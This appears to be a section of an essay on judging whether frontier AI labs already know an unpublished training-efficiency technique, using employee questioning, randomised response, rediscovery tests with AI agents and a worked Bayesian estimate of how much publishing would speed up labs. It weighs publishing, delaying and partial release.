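In a later study of the speedrun, METR interviewed two of its most productive entrants and used an AI model to estimate the work behind the other records. It concluded that a 1% speed-up takes very roughly 16 hours of human work. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours, worth around $250,000 at $150 an hour. The two entrants each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

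A frontier lab could afford many such contests, so expense wouldn't explain why it lacked a technique like these. But ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up. If discoveries inside labs are similarly concentrated, whether a lab knows a technique depends less on its having thousands of employees than on whether one of the few who are talented at this work has looked at the problem.

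The vetter in the example should also ask why the group tried its method. If anyone looking for cheaper training would have tried it, the labs probably have too. If the method came from a restriction that only someone who wants to inspect the model would impose, the starting rate should be lower. The group's failed attempts are useful evidence because they show how many plausible alternatives a lab might have tried instead.

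### Asking people who work at labs

Lab employees may have a smaller information advantage than outsiders imagine. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck and Anders of Redwood Research guess that, for someone trying to make AI go well, an employee's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This isn't an estimate of the typical lead on an efficiency technique, because it covers everything insiders know, and Buck and Anders consider algorithms the least important part. Some secrets last longer. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, by their count.

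Buck and Anders also think that few secrets are common to all the frontier companies, so an employee can usually say only what their own company knows. Even then, the employee may not know everything, because companies restrict information internally. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee probably knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Employees can also be wrong about rivals. The post repeats hearsay that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to improve reasoning with reinforcement learning.

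On the other hand, the post states, without giving a source or date, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla correction before DeepMind published it. If this is right, all three labs had one of the most valuable efficiency discoveries of recent years before the public did. That would be about the best support available for the view that labs find efficiency techniques first.

Employment contracts usually forbid lab employees from discussing unpublished methods, even if they want to help a vetter, and a plain "yes, we use that" would give away the secret. The employer would also want the paper delayed, whether it already had the technique or just learned of it from the draft, because publishing it would mainly help rivals.

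The vetter can reduce this problem by describing only the saving and asking the employee whether it would surprise them. But this still reveals that the saving is possible, and an employee might say "not surprising" out of pride.

Former employees have less reason to protect the company, though many still own shares and remain bound by confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge also goes out of date. A report that the lab didn't have a technique when they left is weak evidence about the lab a year later, but a report that it was using the technique in 2025 remains useful. So the vetter should always ask for a date, and whether the method was used in the main model or only in somebody's experiment.

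A vetter could avoid showing the draft to any lab by using a trusted intermediary. Each lab would give the intermediary a confidential list of its techniques, and the intermediary would compare the draft with the lists and report only that, say, at least three of five labs use the method. This would be a considerable risk for the labs, because a thief could steal all their secrets from one place. Outsiders have reviewed a lab's claims before. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assesses what Anthropic wrote about AI speeding up research. METR also warns that staff surveys on such questions rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

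Labs might find it easier to answer questions about papers that are already public. Vetters could ask these questions using randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing topics. A lab employee takes 100 published papers and secretly tosses a coin for each. After heads, the employee answers "yes, we used this before publication" regardless of the truth, and after tails the employee answers honestly. If 70 answers are "yes", about 50 come from heads. The other 20 come from the roughly 50 honest answers, so the lab had used about 40% of the techniques before publication, give or take 18 percentage points. Nobody else could tell whether an individual "yes" was true. Every "no" would be honest, so the lab would reveal some techniques it had not used, but vetters would have a measured base rate.

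### A rediscovery test

Instead of asking whether a lab has found the technique, the vetter can measure how easily others find it:

1. Write down the problem without the solution, for example "train this model to this level of error with less compute", and supply the code and data that the group started from.
2. Give it to researchers who don't know the group's work, or to AI agents without internet access.
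3. Set a budget of time and chips similar to what the discovery cost.
4. Decide in advance what counts as finding the technique. Proposing the idea, testing it and getting most of the gain should count separately.
5. Count how many succeed at each.

A vetter can also run the test on a few older techniques that labs are known to have used, and a few they are known to have lacked, to see whether the results differ.

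*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used almost this design. Its "shadow evaluations" gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, with no hint of which approaches were promising. The papers' authors rejected both results, grading one 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Yet they noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents had abandoned these hypotheses after small, inconclusive experiments. Counting the agents' ideas, rather than only their finished results, might have led a vetter to record two partial successes instead of two failures.

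First Proof applies the same approach to mathematics, using ten research problems whose solutions the proposers knew but hadn't published (Anthropic, February 2026). OpenAI claimed to have solved six. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses published papers instead. It removes the proposed method from five of them and leaves the data and baseline code. The agent improved on the baseline in only one of 15 attempts, though one of its runs also beat a solution from a prominent 2025 paper.

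The largest test of this kind for training efficiency is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. The company ran 18 models 153 times in total on the version of the speedrun where only the optimizer and related settings may change. The agents had eight H200 chips, up to about eight days and no internet access. Their starting program needed 3,290 training steps, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, the open-weight model Kimi K3 52% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 8%.

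Prime Intellect reports that almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled methods in the literature. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new idea. The best models stood out by experimenting carefully. Weaker models dropped good ideas after one unlucky run or because of bugs in their own code.

An earlier experiment by the company, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Two agents made about 10,000 training runs and beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps, by 60 steps, mostly by combining ideas that people had posted publicly. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

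Agents made less progress in other tests. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, reports that agents recovered 9.3% of human progress and used most of their compute to adjust settings. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a March 2026 record. The best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real speed-ups of about 1.5% and 1%, and two older models achieved none.

Agents can also appear to discover a technique when they are reproducing it from their training data. When METR started its agents from a 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and used techniques from later records that had been in its training data. GPT-5.5 made very similar changes without citing a source. This problem is less likely with an unpublished technique, but closely related techniques may still be in an agent's training data.

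The test is more informative when agents succeed than when they fail. If agents find the technique, a lab with similar agents could find it soon, and may already have. If they fail, they may just be poor at coming up with new ideas, and a human researcher at the lab could still have thought of this one.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 7% to 65%, even if the attempts are independent. Runs of one model usually aren't, because they tend to take similar approaches. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) describes this problem in several agent systems that were given the same earlier papers to work from. Ten people from different universities would be a better sample than ten runs of the same model, but they would cost more and would all learn that the problem has a solution.

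An AI agent that runs on a frontier lab's servers sends the problem, and any solution it finds, to that lab. A vetter who wants to keep these from the labs should use an open-weight model on private chips.

### AI agents inside the labs

Labs now use such agents in their own research, which could make rediscovery faster. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had much more compute. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

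Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. A summary of a July METR note argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies AI agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it does not yet believe its AI research as a whole is moving twice as fast. Both could be true, since faster programmers may have to wait for chips or code review. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

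The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and they have products to sell and, in some cases, regulations to argue for. In August, METR called it "somewhat of a puzzle" that AI-driven optimisation had not clearly accelerated overall progress, even though labs had announced many efficiencies they found with their own tools.

If agents made a lab's research 1.5 times as fast, the lab would find a technique in eight months instead of twelve, so a paper describing it would save the lab less time. But agents also make it easier for the lab to test published ideas, which makes it more likely to adopt one because of a paper. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities, and high-level planning remains a tiny share of what its agents produce. If a lab's staff never thought of making small models easier to inspect, they may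 not have had their agents look into it either.

### A worked estimate

The vetter in the example now has enough for an estimate, though every input is a guess. It starts with a 40% chance that a particular lab uses the method, which is odds of 0.67 to 1. The vetter then multiplies the odds by how much likelier each piece of evidence would be if the lab used the method than if it didn't:

- The search for traces found nothing, which multiplies the odds by 0.9.
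- A lab employee declined to comment and would have done so in either case, so the odds stay the same.
- In the rediscovery test, three of ten agent runs found a working version. The vetter considers this result twice as likely for a method that the lab uses, so the odds double.

The odds that the lab uses the method are 0.67 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.2 to 1. That is a probability of 55%, which leaves a 45% chance that it doesn't.

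Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a lab would adopt the method because of the paper, and that it would do so an average of eight months earlier than otherwise. The expected acceleration in adopting the method is

*0.45 × 0.20 × 8 = 0.7 months*

The effect on the lab's overall progress is much smaller. If the gain shrinks from 1.25 to 1.1 at the lab's scale, the method is equivalent to about three and a half weeks of growth in the lab's compute budget. The lab has a 9% chance (0.45 × 0.20) of getting that benefit, so its expected lead over where it would otherwise have been is about two days. That lead lasts only until the lab would have found the method anyway.

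A vetter who cares about competition between labs may want to know whether all five labs already have the method. If each lab has a 55% chance of having it, and the labs' knowledge is independent, the chance that all five have it is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So even though each lab probably has the method, there is about a 95% chance that at least one lacks it.

Publication also saves the slowest lab more time, an average of about 12.6 months instead of eight, if a lab without the method has the same chance of finding it every month. The expected acceleration for that lab is 0.95 × 0.20 × 12.6, or 2.4 months, more than three times the figure for a single lab chosen in advance.

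In reality, the labs' knowledge is correlated because they hire from each other and work on the same problems. Suppose half of such methods are obvious and any given lab has a 90% chance of using each one, while the other half are obscure and the chance is 19%. The average is still 55%, but the chance that all five labs use the method rises to 30%, and the expected acceleration for the last lab falls to 2.0 months.

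The vetter can then vary one input at a time for a single lab and see how the full product, including the logarithm of the gain, changes.

| Input | Range tried | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 20% to 60% | 2.6 |
| Chance of adoption because of the paper | 5% to 50% | 10 |
| Gain at the lab's scale | 1.02 to 1.25 | 11 |
| Months by which adoption comes earlier | 2 to 24 | 12 |

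The starting rate matters least in this example, though it gets most of the attention in arguments about publishing. It would matter much more only if the vetter could become nearly certain that labs already know the technique. Raising the estimate from 55% to 95% would cut the expected impact to a ninth. Evidence that moves the estimate from 40% to 55% is hardly worth collecting by comparison.

The time saved matters most over these ranges, and the vetter can partly gauge it by asking how many other groups are close to the same result. The gain at scale is the easiest to investigate, because the group could measure it in models of 100 million, 300 million and one billion parameters. If the gain shrinks steadily as models get larger, the method would help the labs little. If it grows, the method deserves much more caution than two days would suggest.

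### Objections to this approach

Someone who wants to publish can excuse any paper by claiming that labs already know the technique. Labs are large and secretive, so their silence never rules this out. A vetter can guard against this excuse by writing down beforehand which findings would lower the estimated probability that labs know the technique, and by how much. If no finding could bring it below 50%, the vetter is assuming that labs probably know. Caution can be equally hard to refute, because nobody can prove that all the labs have a technique, and a vetter could use that to justify withholding every paper.

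Small errors also add up. Suppose vetters approve 100 papers a year like the one in the example because an expected lead of two days seems negligible. Each lead lasts eight months, so about 67 are active at any time, and together they put the lab almost five months ahead. Techniques overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but not negligible. Vetters who all read the same arguments may also make the same mistake, in which case their errors won't cancel out. If a lab really uses 30% of such techniques and the vetters all believe it uses 55%, they underestimate the impact of every paper by about a third.

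Withholding also does harm, mostly to people without a frontier lab's resources. METR estimates that a speedrun entrant needs about two hours of work for a 1% speed-up with an imported idea, but eight times as long with an invented one. This is partly because entrants imported most ideas early on, when large improvements were still easy. Still, a frontier lab has the resources to invent what it can't read, and a small group that wants inspectable models often doesn't. If 20 such groups each spend two months reinventing a withheld method, they waste more than three years of work in total.

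### Publishing, delaying or releasing a part

Delaying publication is an option between full publication and secrecy. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a six-month delay would cut the expected acceleration for one lab by about half, because the lab has a fair chance of finding the method in the meantime. Everyone else would also wait six months. A delay is most useful when the vetter is waiting for something, such as the results of the scaling test. It is least useful when another group is about to publish, because the authors would lose credit and little else would change.

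Releasing the idea without the code is a common compromise, but it may hurt the small groups that publication was meant to help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken software. A lab with thousands of agents could probably rebuild missing code within days, while a small group with a few chips would find it much harder.

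Researchers could instead publish the recipe for small models and leave out any tests on larger ones. Small users would lose almost nothing, while a lab would have to pay for its own test before trusting the method. This works only while no one else has better evidence of how the method performs on larger models, since a lab can afford a bigger test than the researchers can.

Researchers with a new training method could also release trained models without explaining how they made them. People could then inspect or use a small model, but its parameters would not reveal the optimizer or schedule. This would not work for an architectural technique, which anyone can read off an open-weight model. Others also could not train their own versions or check the researchers' claims, and every lab could infer from the models' performance that there is something worth finding.

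In the example, the vetter would probably recommend publication, because an expected lead of two days seems too small to justify withholding a method that others need. If the gain grew with scale, the vetter might instead suggest releasing the trained models immediately and the method after a delay.

### Recording estimates and scoring them

Vetters could test their estimates by writing them down and checking them later. For each paper, the vetter would record the chance that each lab already uses the technique, the chance that another group publishes it within six months, and the expected gain at scale. A simple way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A vetter who said 55% would score (1 − 0.55)², or about 0.20, if the lab used the technique, and about 0.30 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25,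 so a vetter's probabilities are useful only if their average score is lower than that.

With 50 resolved cases, a vetter could distinguish a true rate of 55% from one of 30% fairly reliably. But whether a lab had already used a technique may stay unknown for years, and the cases that do resolve won't be typical, because labs like to announce that they were first. Predictions about other groups are easier to check because their publications are dated.

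Papers that a vetter delays are especially useful for this, because once a group publishes, nobody can observe how long the next discovery would have taken. If the group waits, the vetter can see whether someone else publishes the same method in the meantime. That is direct evidence about the time saved, the input with the widest effect in the table above. The group can protect its claim to priority by posting a cryptographic hash of the draft, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but later proves that the group had written it by that date.
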